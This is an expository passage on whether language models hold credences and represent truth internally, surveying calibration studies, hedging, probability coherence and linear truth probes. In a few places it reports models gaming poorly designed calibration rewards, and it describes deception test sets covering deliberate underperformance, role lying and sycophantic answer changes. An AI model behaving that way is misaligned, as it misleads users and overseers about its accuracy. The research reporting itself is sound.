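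The expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the fraction of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its band. Anne and Ben each have an error of 0, and Carla has an error of 0.09.

### Three ways to measure confidence

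Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage or reading off the probability of "True", as mentioned in the first section. They can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model asked who directed the film *Fight Club* names David Fincher in 95 runs out of 100, its confidence by this measure is 95%. If it names Fincher in 40 runs, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, its confidence in Fincher is 40%.

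These measures can give different results for the same model. It might name Fincher in 80 runs out of 100, give "True" a probability of 0.9, and write "99%" when asked how sure it is. The first figure also depends on a setting called temperature, which makes the selection of tokens more or less predictable. With only two possible answers, the odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. If the odds are 4 to 1 at temperature 1, they become 16 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 2 to 1 at temperature 2. The share of runs in which the model names Fincher therefore rises from 80% to 94% at the lower temperature and falls to 67% at the higher one, without any change to the network's weights.

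A model's answers can also vary when there is no doubt about any fact. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) gives the example "Where is the bank?", which might be about money or a river. A model that gives each kind of answer half the time may still be sure where both banks are. Its 50% confidence then measures uncertainty about what the question means, and there is no single claim in which it could be a credence.

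### Keeling and Street's doubts

The first of three claims Keeling and Street defend is that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. Many researchers say they want honest models, whose reports match an internal state, while someone who only wanted useful numbers wouldn't care where they came from. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, for instance, warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", which makes sense as a warning only if there could be something more than imitation.

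The second claim is that models may well have credences but the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real mental state of the kind people have, which combines with desires to explain what someone does, rather than the economist's notion of a number that merely fits a pattern of choices. One argument for credences is that they would explain some of what models can do. A model that moves through a simulated building by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describes the layout, might be relying on degrees of confidence about where the rooms are. But learned patterns in language might explain the same success. Probes that read truth from a network's activations are also suggestive, but Keeling and Street point out that a probe would work just as well if a model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. A state could also be belief-like without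 coming in degrees.

Their third, sceptical claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them, so most statements about how confident a model is could be false. When a model writes a percentage, its tokens are sampled at random according to their probabilities, so it might have written another number. Repeating the question addresses this randomness, and sampling from all tokens at a temperature of 1 removes the distortion from settings. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect a credence.

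Output probabilities raise the bridging problem from the first section, and Keeling and Street work through the obvious solutions. One is to equate the model's credence in a claim with the probability of "Yes", but "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, so their probabilities should count too. Some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", which suggests dividing the total for "yes" words by the total for "yes" and "no" words. Suppose the "yes" words get 0.60, the "no" words 0.15, "probably" 0.20 and irrelevant tokens 0.05. This formula gives 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80, but it leaves out "probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim as much as "yes" does. There is no obvious way to combine a 20% chance of writing "probably" with a 60% chance of writing "yes".

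Rewording is a more serious difficulty. Models can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although a system that follows the equivalence schema should have the same credence in both claims. If the gap is large, it is hard to say which claim the model has a credence in. The argument from chance is weaker, because a noisy instrument can still measure something. People also give different numbers when they state their confidence on different days, and this doesn't show that they have no credences.

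The worry that a model's confidence only imitates people's can be tested. A calibrated person is confident about what she is likely to get right, and a model gets different things right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, when the answer is 1. A careful person would be almost certain of her answer, so a model that only imitated her would be too. A model that expressed its own chance of being right would report much less confidence. If, across many questions of this sort, a model's confidence were lower where it tends to make mistakes, imitation would be a poor explanation. The model might still have learned the pattern from articles about language models' mistakes, but people also learn about their own weaknesses from others.

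### What makes base models calibrated

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study of these questions by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022), supplied a measure that researchers still use, the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The models it tested are long out of date, but later work has repeatedly found the pattern it helped establish, that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and post-training makes their calibration worse.

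Multiple-choice questions avoid much of the bridging problem, because a single letter stands for the whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied open questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. They had each model answer a question 50 times at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones.

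Their explanation is based on the training loss. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a network's answers agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The network could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely, so training should already have removed the mismatch. But the network can do this only if it can predict, before the first word, how its answers will be distributed among the possible meanings. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the distribution from the question alone. Calibration was better in models where the add-on learned to do this more easily.

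The same idea predicts that a chain of thought will disrupt calibration, since a model can't predict its answer to a problem before working through it. Base models did become underconfident on mathematics questions when they reasoned first. The most common answer to a school arithmetic problem was almost always right, but it made up a smaller share of the model's answers than its accuracy warranted.

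This partly supplies the explanation that Keeling and Street found missing, because it explains why the spread of a model's answers should indicate how likely they are to be right. It also connects confidence with meanings instead of particular words. But the theory predicts a match with the kind of answers that appear in the training text, which may be false. A base model that said in 70 runs out of 100 that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would fit the theory. Anticipating that one will probably say "Paris" is also different from believing that the capital is Paris, since an actor who knows his lines can anticipate saying "Paris" without believing it.

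### What post-training does to confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further on example replies were better calibrated than a third, which had additional training on pairs of replies with one marked as better. This fits the theory, because training on example replies keeps the next-token loss, while training on comparisons drops it.

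*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how post-training affected calibration in six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it made the models' probabilities worse estimates of whether their answers were right, increasing calibration error by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points of error.

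The researchers also asked about each of the four options separately, and the results depended heavily on how they measured confidence. For the smaller Gemma 3 base model, the calibration error was 0.02 when they used the probability of "True" and 0.46 when they used the percentage the model wrote. If the probability and the percentage both measured one credence, at least one measured it very badly. Nikas and colleagues likewise found in preliminary tests that output probabilities were better calibrated than written percentages. But better calibration doesn't show that the token probability is closer to a credence, since people can have badly calibrated credences.

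In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The model was more confident when the answer appeared as its own, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "True", 18 for written percentages, and 27 for a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". A person may reasonably trust her own answer more than a stranger's, because she remembers working it out. These models had not worked out the answers, since the researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's own reply, including the three wrong ones. One could say that the model treated the transcript as evidence that it had chosen the answer for a reason. If so, it gave that evidence a lot of weight on questions it could have considered afresh.

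Rewards for checkable answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers used such rewards to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, and it became more confident during training even when its answers were wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes much of the problem to developers reporting accuracy but usually not calibration, so that training improves accuracy while making calibration worse.

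Developers can change the reward instead. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), researchers combined the point for a correct answer with a Brier score for the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of x, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²].

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, x, equals its true chance of being right, p, and that maximum is p². A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. In the experiments, this training improved both accuracy and calibration.

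The relative weight of the two parts matters. If developers doubled the weight on the Brier score, the best expected reward for an honest attempt would be p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a hard question, a model could then do better by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models gamed badly designed rewards in this general way and lost accuracy mostly on harder questions. Some rewards that resist gaming still left models relatively overconfident, and others left them relatively underconfident.

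A stated confidence therefore partly reflects a developer's choice of reward. It may still be a credence, because people can also learn from penalties to judge their own reliability better, as weather forecasters do. But the training makes calibration weaker evidence that the number expresses a belief. A developer can train the number directly, and a model could learn to produce it from surface features of a question, such as its length or subject, without representing the answer as likely or unlikely to be true.

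### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning

Most people express doubt in words, not percentages, and so do most models in ordinary use. A model's "perhaps" might express a definite degree of confidence even if it means something different from a person's, as long as the model always uses it the same way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in sentences containing each hedge, such as "I think" or "it is likely that", by checking how often the model's other answers to the same question contradicted those sentences.

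The confidence that accompanied a hedging phrase was fairly predictable on new questions from the same set, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On questions from a different set, the average error was between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So a phrase that accompanied a confidence of 0.8 in one subject might accompany a confidence of little more than 0.5 in another.

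The order of the hedges was usually more stable across question sets when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When they left it out, the correlation between the rankings on different question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen3 model they tested, although one small model showed no drop. For most of the models whose figures they highlight, then, readers can tell a good deal about how consistent the model's answers are from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but much less from which hedge it contains.

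The results suggest that models' hedges give at most a coarse signal of doubt, and that their wording varies with the subject. The hedges do not seem to be mere decoration, since decoration would not distinguish hedged sentences from plain ones. This reading depends on treating consistency as the model's real confidence, a step that Keeling and Street question. If consistency is a poor measure of credence, the hedges might reflect the model's confidence better or worse than they appear to.

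Another experiment avoids this problem by putting all the evidence in the question. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, told models that a toy was in a red, a green or a blue box, and tested whether they could choose correctly between "has to" and "may". The toy "has to" be in the blue box if the red and green boxes are ruled out, but it only "may" be there if just the red box is. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) chose the right expression between 51% and 72% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Four models with 70 or 72 billion parameters scored between 80% and 95%.

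The researchers also counted how often each model got both versions of a story right. The weakest did so 2.4% of the time, as one would expect if it chose the same expression nearly every time, and the best did so 90.7% of the time. All eight models date from 2024, and newer ones may do the task easily. Success would show that a model can match its words to the strength of evidence laid out for it, but not that its own doubts, about questions where nobody has listed the possibilities, guide its choice of words in the same way.

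### Whether the numbers add up

Credences should also be consistent with one another. Someone who has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't has made a mistake whether or not it rains. If she treats these numbers as fair prices for bets that pay £1, she will spend £1.30 on the pair and get back £1. If she gives 0.3 to each, she will sell the pair for 60p and have to pay out £1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many think the possibility of such losses shows that rational credences obey the laws of probability.

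Calibration on one form of a question doesn't guarantee this. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested it with 160 items, most of them pairs of sentences where the first might entail the second, contradict it or do neither. They asked separately whether each of the three labels applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B without a chain of thought, the sum was off by 0.293 on average when the researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, and by 0.122 when they asked the model to write down probabilities. With the first-token method, the model answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs of questions.

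Each question went in a separate request, so the model couldn't subtract its earlier answer from 1. On average, the first-token probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 1, while the written ones added up to more than 1. It is therefore hard to treat either method as a slightly inaccurate measure of one underlying credence. At least on these questions, the first-token probabilities behave more like responses to the wording, and a model that gives both p and its negation a probability of 0.3 has no single degree of belief that p.

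Incoherence also occurs outside next-token training. The researchers tested Jev, which its developer built to return calibrated probabilities instead of text. Its error was only 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, even though exactly one label could apply. Psychologists have found that people's probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities also tend to add up to more than 1, and we still credit those people with degrees of belief.

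The size of the failures matters, as does whether all models share them. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up almost perfectly. This is better evidence for credences than calibration is, because it shows that the probability depends on the claim rather than on how it is worded. But a model's probabilities can add up to 1 without affecting anything else it does. If a model writes that there is a 40% chance the last train has gone, and a user asks it to plan the journey home, a credence of 0.4 should lead it to look for another way back. If it planned the journey as though the train were certain to be there, the probability it gave, though coherent, would have played no part in its decision.

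## Whether models mark statements as true or false internally

A model's stated probability may play no part in what it does, so we can't tell from its words whether it internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. Researchers have looked for this distinction in models' activations, mostly by training probes on them.

### How a linear probe works

A network processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. To train a linear probe, researchers first collect statements that they can label with confidence, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Spain" (false). They feed each statement into the model and record the list of numbers at one layer, usually for the last token, because by then the network has processed the whole statement. They then fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the formula

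probability that the statement is true = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

gives high values for the true statements and low values for the false ones. Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Taken together, the weights define a truth direction. The model itself does not change. Finally, the researchers test the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects and in other wordings.

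The choice of test statements matters a great deal. Suppose a network had only two activations. The first is positive when the two names in a statement are closely associated, as Paris and France are, and the second is positive when the statement is true. In affirmative statements the two always agree, so a probe trained only on those will rely more on whichever varies more. If that is association, it might end up with weights of 2 and 1:

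| Statement | Association | Truth | 2 × association + truth | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Paris is in Spain | −2 | −1 | −5 | 0.01 |
| Paris is not in Spain | −2 | 1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Paris is not in France | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.95 |

The probe is right about both affirmative statements and wrong about both negated ones, although the network represents the truth of all four. So a probe may fail because the researchers found the wrong direction, and it may pass a narrow test because they found something that only correlates with truth.

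### Searching without labels

Labels are a problem for anyone who hopes to learn what a model represents on questions that people cannot answer or tend to get wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They took yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then searched for a direction along which the two versions received opposite verdicts, by minimising the sum of two losses:

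consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Here p(yes) is the probe's output for the version that ends in "Yes", and p(no) is its output for the version that ends in "No". If a probe gives both versions 0.9, the consistency loss is 0.64 and the confidence loss is 0.81. If it gives both 0.5, the consistency loss is 0, but the confidence loss is 0.25. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 bring the total close to 0. To stop the probe from just detecting which word came last, the researchers subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions.

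Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method's accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The average excludes a sixth model because its training had included most of the test questions. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. This suggests that the activations can contain the right answer when the output doesn't. But the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the models. The method's accuracy was also only 61.7% for GPT-J, the only one of the six built like today's chat models.

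The method also has a flaw in principle. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. The probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are 0, even though the probe doesn't track which answer is true.

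The property the search finds then depends on what is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to detect whether a review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50%, and many of them detected the added word perfectly instead. The activations still separated positive reviews from negative ones, though less prominently, so the failure was in the search rather than the model.

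### Probes that fail on negations

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained their probes on labeled statements, and in 2023 they reported that the probes worked even on subjects left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, a model with 33 billion parameters, and tested them on simple negations. At the last layer, the probes were 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of their training, but only 41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including those about science, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer.

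Burns's method did no better on the same model, with an accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average score of 0.97 and sentences with it an average of 0.04. It had found a grammatical difference between the sentences in each pair rather than a difference in truth.

These results are strong evidence that the probes were not detecting truth. They are weaker evidence about whether LLaMA itself represents truth, because a probe can rely on something that correlates with truth even when a better signal is available, as in the example about Paris.

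### Truth directions in larger models

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements, reasoning that a probe can't find a truth the model hasn't learned. The statements were about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger, and included negations of some of these. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When they plotted the activations of the two larger models in two dimensions, the true and false statements on each subject formed visibly separate groups.

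They also used a simpler kind of probe, which takes as its direction the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

In the two larger models, every kind of probe trained on statements comparing two numbers was over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This is impressive because the two subjects share almost no vocabulary. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the wording alone could explain this accuracy. A classifier given only the words and short phrases in the statements scored 0.49 on the same test, about chance, while the published probes scored 0.97.

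Probes did much worse when trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, scoring 0.07 in the 13-billion model and 0.55 in the 70-billion one. The word-based classifier scored 0, presumably because a large first number makes a "larger than" statement likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement likely to be false. A probe that scores 0.07 separates true statements from false ones very well but labels them the wrong way round. A score of 0.55 is only about as good as guessing, so a probe needs varied training statements even in the larger model.

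### Layers, counting and sums

Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation in 2024 by means of two directions. In simplified form, they described the activations for a statement as

average + τ × (general direction) + τ × p × (polarity direction),

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart, because p is always 1. If the polarity direction is the longer of the two, the probe will get negated statements backwards, as in the table above. Training on both kinds of statement isolates the general direction. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted such a direction in Qwen3-32B, and it separated true from false perfectly among both affirmative and negated statements.

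*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the balance between the two directions changes as the network processes a statement. It covered four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements about cities were nearly perfect on new ones from the fourth of 32 layers onwards. On negated statements, the probes scored about 0 from the fourth to the tenth layer and did well only from the middle layers onwards. Researchers who tested only a single early layer would have concluded that the model had no general truth signal, and testing only later layers would have kept them from seeing how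 it develops.

Using a later layer did not fix the probes' failures on harder statements. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" scored 0.82 on that task, but one trained on similar statements about two cities scored 0.57 on it. The model evidently had some information about whether the longer statements were true, but not along the direction that worked for shorter ones. Probes trained on sums with two operations likewise scored under 0.65 on sums with three.

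It isn't clear that a model should be able to judge a statement like (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 immediately. Most people have to work it out, and the probes read the activations before the model had written any reasoning. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so they can't say how many of the sums the models could do. But their results show that a truth direction fitted to remembered facts is unreliable for claims that take several steps to check.

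Instructions also affect how models represent truth. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities made the best direction for separating true from false nearly perpendicular to the earlier one. But in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 25, the question helped probes trained on sums classify statements about cities, so asking a model to judge a statement may lead it to represent different kinds of truth more similarly.

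### One truth or several

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular to one another, which it gives as the reason probes fail to transfer. Others have concluded from such findings that a model has several distinct notions of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that nearly perpendicular probes can still rank statements in almost the same order, which is a good reason to be cautious about this inference. For example, probes with weights (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) are over 89 degrees apart, but if the second and third activations hardly vary from one statement to the next, both rankings depend mostly on the first. Something like this happens in Llama-3.3-70B, where most of the variation in 8,192 activations lies along fewer than 100 directions. When Ying and colleagues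 adjusted the angles for this uneven variation, they could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer.

Ying and colleagues tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. These probes also did well on most existing tests of deception, which included insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in a role, but they failed on two new sets, scoring about 0.55. In one set, the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and in the other it had been prompted to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, so there was a general direction that the narrower training had not found. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, from some that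 work for all kinds of statements to some that work for only one.

A view between the two extremes fits the evidence better than either a single notion of truth or many unrelated ones. However, a probe has thousands of weights, so researchers who train it on every set of statements they plan to test have shown only that one direction can separate true from false across those sets. The result would be stronger if the same direction also worked on a kind of statement absent from the training data.

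### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes should allow for the possibility that a model may have no information about whether a statement is true or false. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines, and the meanings of words. Some statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model could have learned whether they were true.

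Standard probes often confidently classified statements that were neither true nor false as one or the other. They did the same at words such as "the" and "of", before the sentence contained a claim, and they transferred poorly from one subject to another. An alternative method trained three probes for each model, one to pick out true statements, one for false statements, and one for statements that were neither. These probes used every token instead of only the last, and combining them gave better transfer. Some of the standard probes' poor performance comes from the scoring, which required them to recognise a category that was missing from their training.

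Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites. Opposite directions would lie on one line and have an effective rank of 1, but the measured value was 1.93 out of a possible 2. This could mean that a model represents falsehood as something more than the absence of truth, but the third category could also produce the same result. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and meaningless ones at (0, 1). True and false are then exact opposites, but the best direction for separating true statements from both other groups is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the best direction for separating false ones, (−1, −1).

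The evidence for a separate "neither" signal is therefore stronger than the evidence that true and false are not opposites. But that signal may reflect unfamiliar names rather than missing evidence. Researchers could test this by using familiar names in statements that nobody can settle, such as "Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural cases.

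### What the signal might stand for

Even a probe that worked on every subject might be detecting something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. Some of these possible correlates are easier to rule out than others.

The truth signal in the models Marks and Tegmark studied reflects more than how probable the text is, which would be the simplest alternative explanation. They tested this with negated statements, where a probable word can make the sentence false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. They also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, and these probes did worse than chance on the sets where probable statements tend to be false.

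Researchers could separate truth from what most people say by checking whether a probe trained on uncontroversial facts marks "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" as false in a model whose training text mostly affirmed it. None of the studies above ran this test. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements and say they can't distinguish truth from common belief. Kenneth Li and colleagues found directions related to truthfulness using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular mistakes. But a probe trained with labels on such questions can learn which answers experts endorse, so their result doesn't show whether a direction learned from plain facts would also work on these questions.

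Separating truth from what a careful source would say is harder still. Before the 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers, and a model trained only on text from that time would probably represent this as true. A well-informed person at the time would have made the same mistake, so it would not show that the model lacked a representation of truth. A fairer test would give the model case records that pointed to a bacterium without stating the conclusion, and check whether the signal changed before any source had stated it. None of the probe studies above attempted this.

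A signal could also stand for the opinion of whoever is speaking in the text. Farquhar and colleagues added a character called Alice to the film reviews, with a note that she was an expert and that everyone copied her answers. Probes trained without labels then predicted what Alice thought of a review rather than whether the review was positive. The activations contained both kinds of information, so the model could separate her opinion from the content of the review. Researchers therefore can't use consistency alone to determine which of the two a probe detects.

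### Truth within the present text

One reason to expect a truth signal to depend on context is that true statements tend to appear together, so a network can predict text better if it registers whether what it has read so far is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studied this in a very small network. Each training text contained two facts, comparable to two people's birthplaces. In 80% of the texts both were correct, and in the rest both were chosen at random from 20 places. The second birthplace was therefore correct about 99% of the time when the first was correct, but only 5% of the time when the first was wrong. The network developed a truth direction and used it to adjust its confidence in the second fact. A signal that arose this way would carry information about the reliability of the text as well as about the world.

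The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on empirical facts also worked on statements about fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". People call such statements true as well, meaning true in the story, so this isn't a sign of confusion. But it suggests that the direction marks what someone who knew the subject would assert.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this dependence most directly, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a direction that separated right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, wrong answers scored higher along the direction than right ones. The direction had apparently tracked the answer the model was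 supposed to give, which is usually the true one.

The researchers therefore fitted a new direction that worked on opposite day too, and tested it on conversations. In one, the model's scripted lines praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended with the model calling itself a god. For questions related to the conversation, the positions of true and false answers along the new direction reversed, so false answers looked true. Answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly where they were. The effect appeared even though another system had written the script, but it was much weaker when the text was openly presented as a science-fiction story.

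The model seems to represent what is true according to the role it is playing, on the subjects where that role has a view. The conversation changed the signal more than a clearly labelled story did. If the signal stood only for truth within the present text, the story should have changed it just as much, and if it stood for truth whatever the context, neither should have changed it. The model also seems less likely to have been responding to evidence, because the script gave it no good evidence about chakras, and when two sides argued in another script, the signal swung back and forth with the speaker.

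Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed true and false statements in short conversations and tested two models with 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on single statements worked well if the conversation ended with the falsehood, but poorly if small talk followed it. Adding a final request to check the conversation for lies improved performance a great deal. A request to count its letters also helped, though less. The information is evidently still present after the small talk, but the activations at the last token reflect what the model is about to do next.

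### Uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement is that a single method of reading truth must work across subjects. There is good evidence that some models meet it for short statements of remembered fact. A direction fitted to varied examples separates true statements from false ones across different subjects and in negations, and neither vocabulary nor probability explains this. Models don't meet the requirement for counting, multi-step sums, some kinds of deception or longer conversations unless researchers train the probe on similar cases or change the prompt. This makes probes less useful for questions where nobody knows the answer. The largest models in these experiments had about 70 billion parameters, and the signal was more general in larger models, so the best systems of 2026 may do better.

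To test use, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations and watched the output. They showed the model a few statements about Spanish words labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one more to label. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect of shifting a false statement along the truth direction is

(D after the shift − D for false statements) ÷ (D for true statements − D for false statements).

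For example, if D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a shift that raises it from −0.8 to 0.56 covers 85% of the gap, so the effect is 0.85. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations had that average effect when shifting from false to true, and 0.97 when shifting from true to false. A direction found by ordinary probe training had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements about equally well. So the model may rely much less on some directions than on others, even when researchers can read truth accurately from them.

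A direction computed from likely and unlikely text also had large effects, of 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability are very closely correlated for statements about Spanish words, so shifting either may produce the same label. Repeating the experiment on negated statements would separate them, but Marks and Tegmark reported interventions only on affirmative statements.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested a truth direction on ordinary text instead of labels. They shifted the activations along it just before the end of an unfinished sentence, such as "The city of Riga is in", and compared the change in the probability of the correct ending with the change for a random one. On average across the 16 models, the shift modestly favoured the correct ending. Ying and colleagues found that shifting activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made Llama-3.3-70B more confident in correct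 answers relative to wrong ones, but shifting them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

Evidence for uniformity and evidence for use therefore come partly from different directions, and no single direction has clearly met both requirements outside simple facts. The tests of use also measured only how the model labelled a statement, finished a sentence or chose an answer. They did not measure whether a model would stop recommending an umbrella if its activations marked "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false.

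## What models do when a claim conflicts with well-supported data

Researchers can also test a model without altering its activations, by giving it a reason to change its answer and checking whether the answer changes by the right amount. That amount depends on what the new claim conflicts with and how good the evidence is on each side.

### Four kinds of conflict

Experiments show that goldfish can remember things for months, but many people believe they forget everything within three seconds. Suppose that most of the texts about goldfish memory in a model's training data repeat this myth, and a user shows the model a document that repeats it too. The document agrees with most texts but conflicts with reliable sources. A model that rejects the document's claim must be doing more than repeating the most common claim. Rejecting "water is an element" shows much less, because most texts and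 reliable sources agree that it is false. Even rejecting the goldfish myth does not show that the model can tell truth from expert opinion.

A claim can also conflict with the model's other commitments. If a model accepts that goldfish learn to gather where their owner feeds them, it cannot consistently accept that goldfish have a three-second memory, because this learning requires a longer one. Rejecting the claim for this reason shows coherence, which a model could also have if most of its commitments were false.

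Finally, a claim can conflict with an observation. An owner might ring a bell at every feeding for a month, stop for two weeks, and then see the fish swim up when she rings it again. This kind of conflict tests sensitivity to truth most directly, because the fish's behavior doesn't depend on what anyone has written. However, most experiments on language models give the model a written report instead of an observation, and the report may be wrong.

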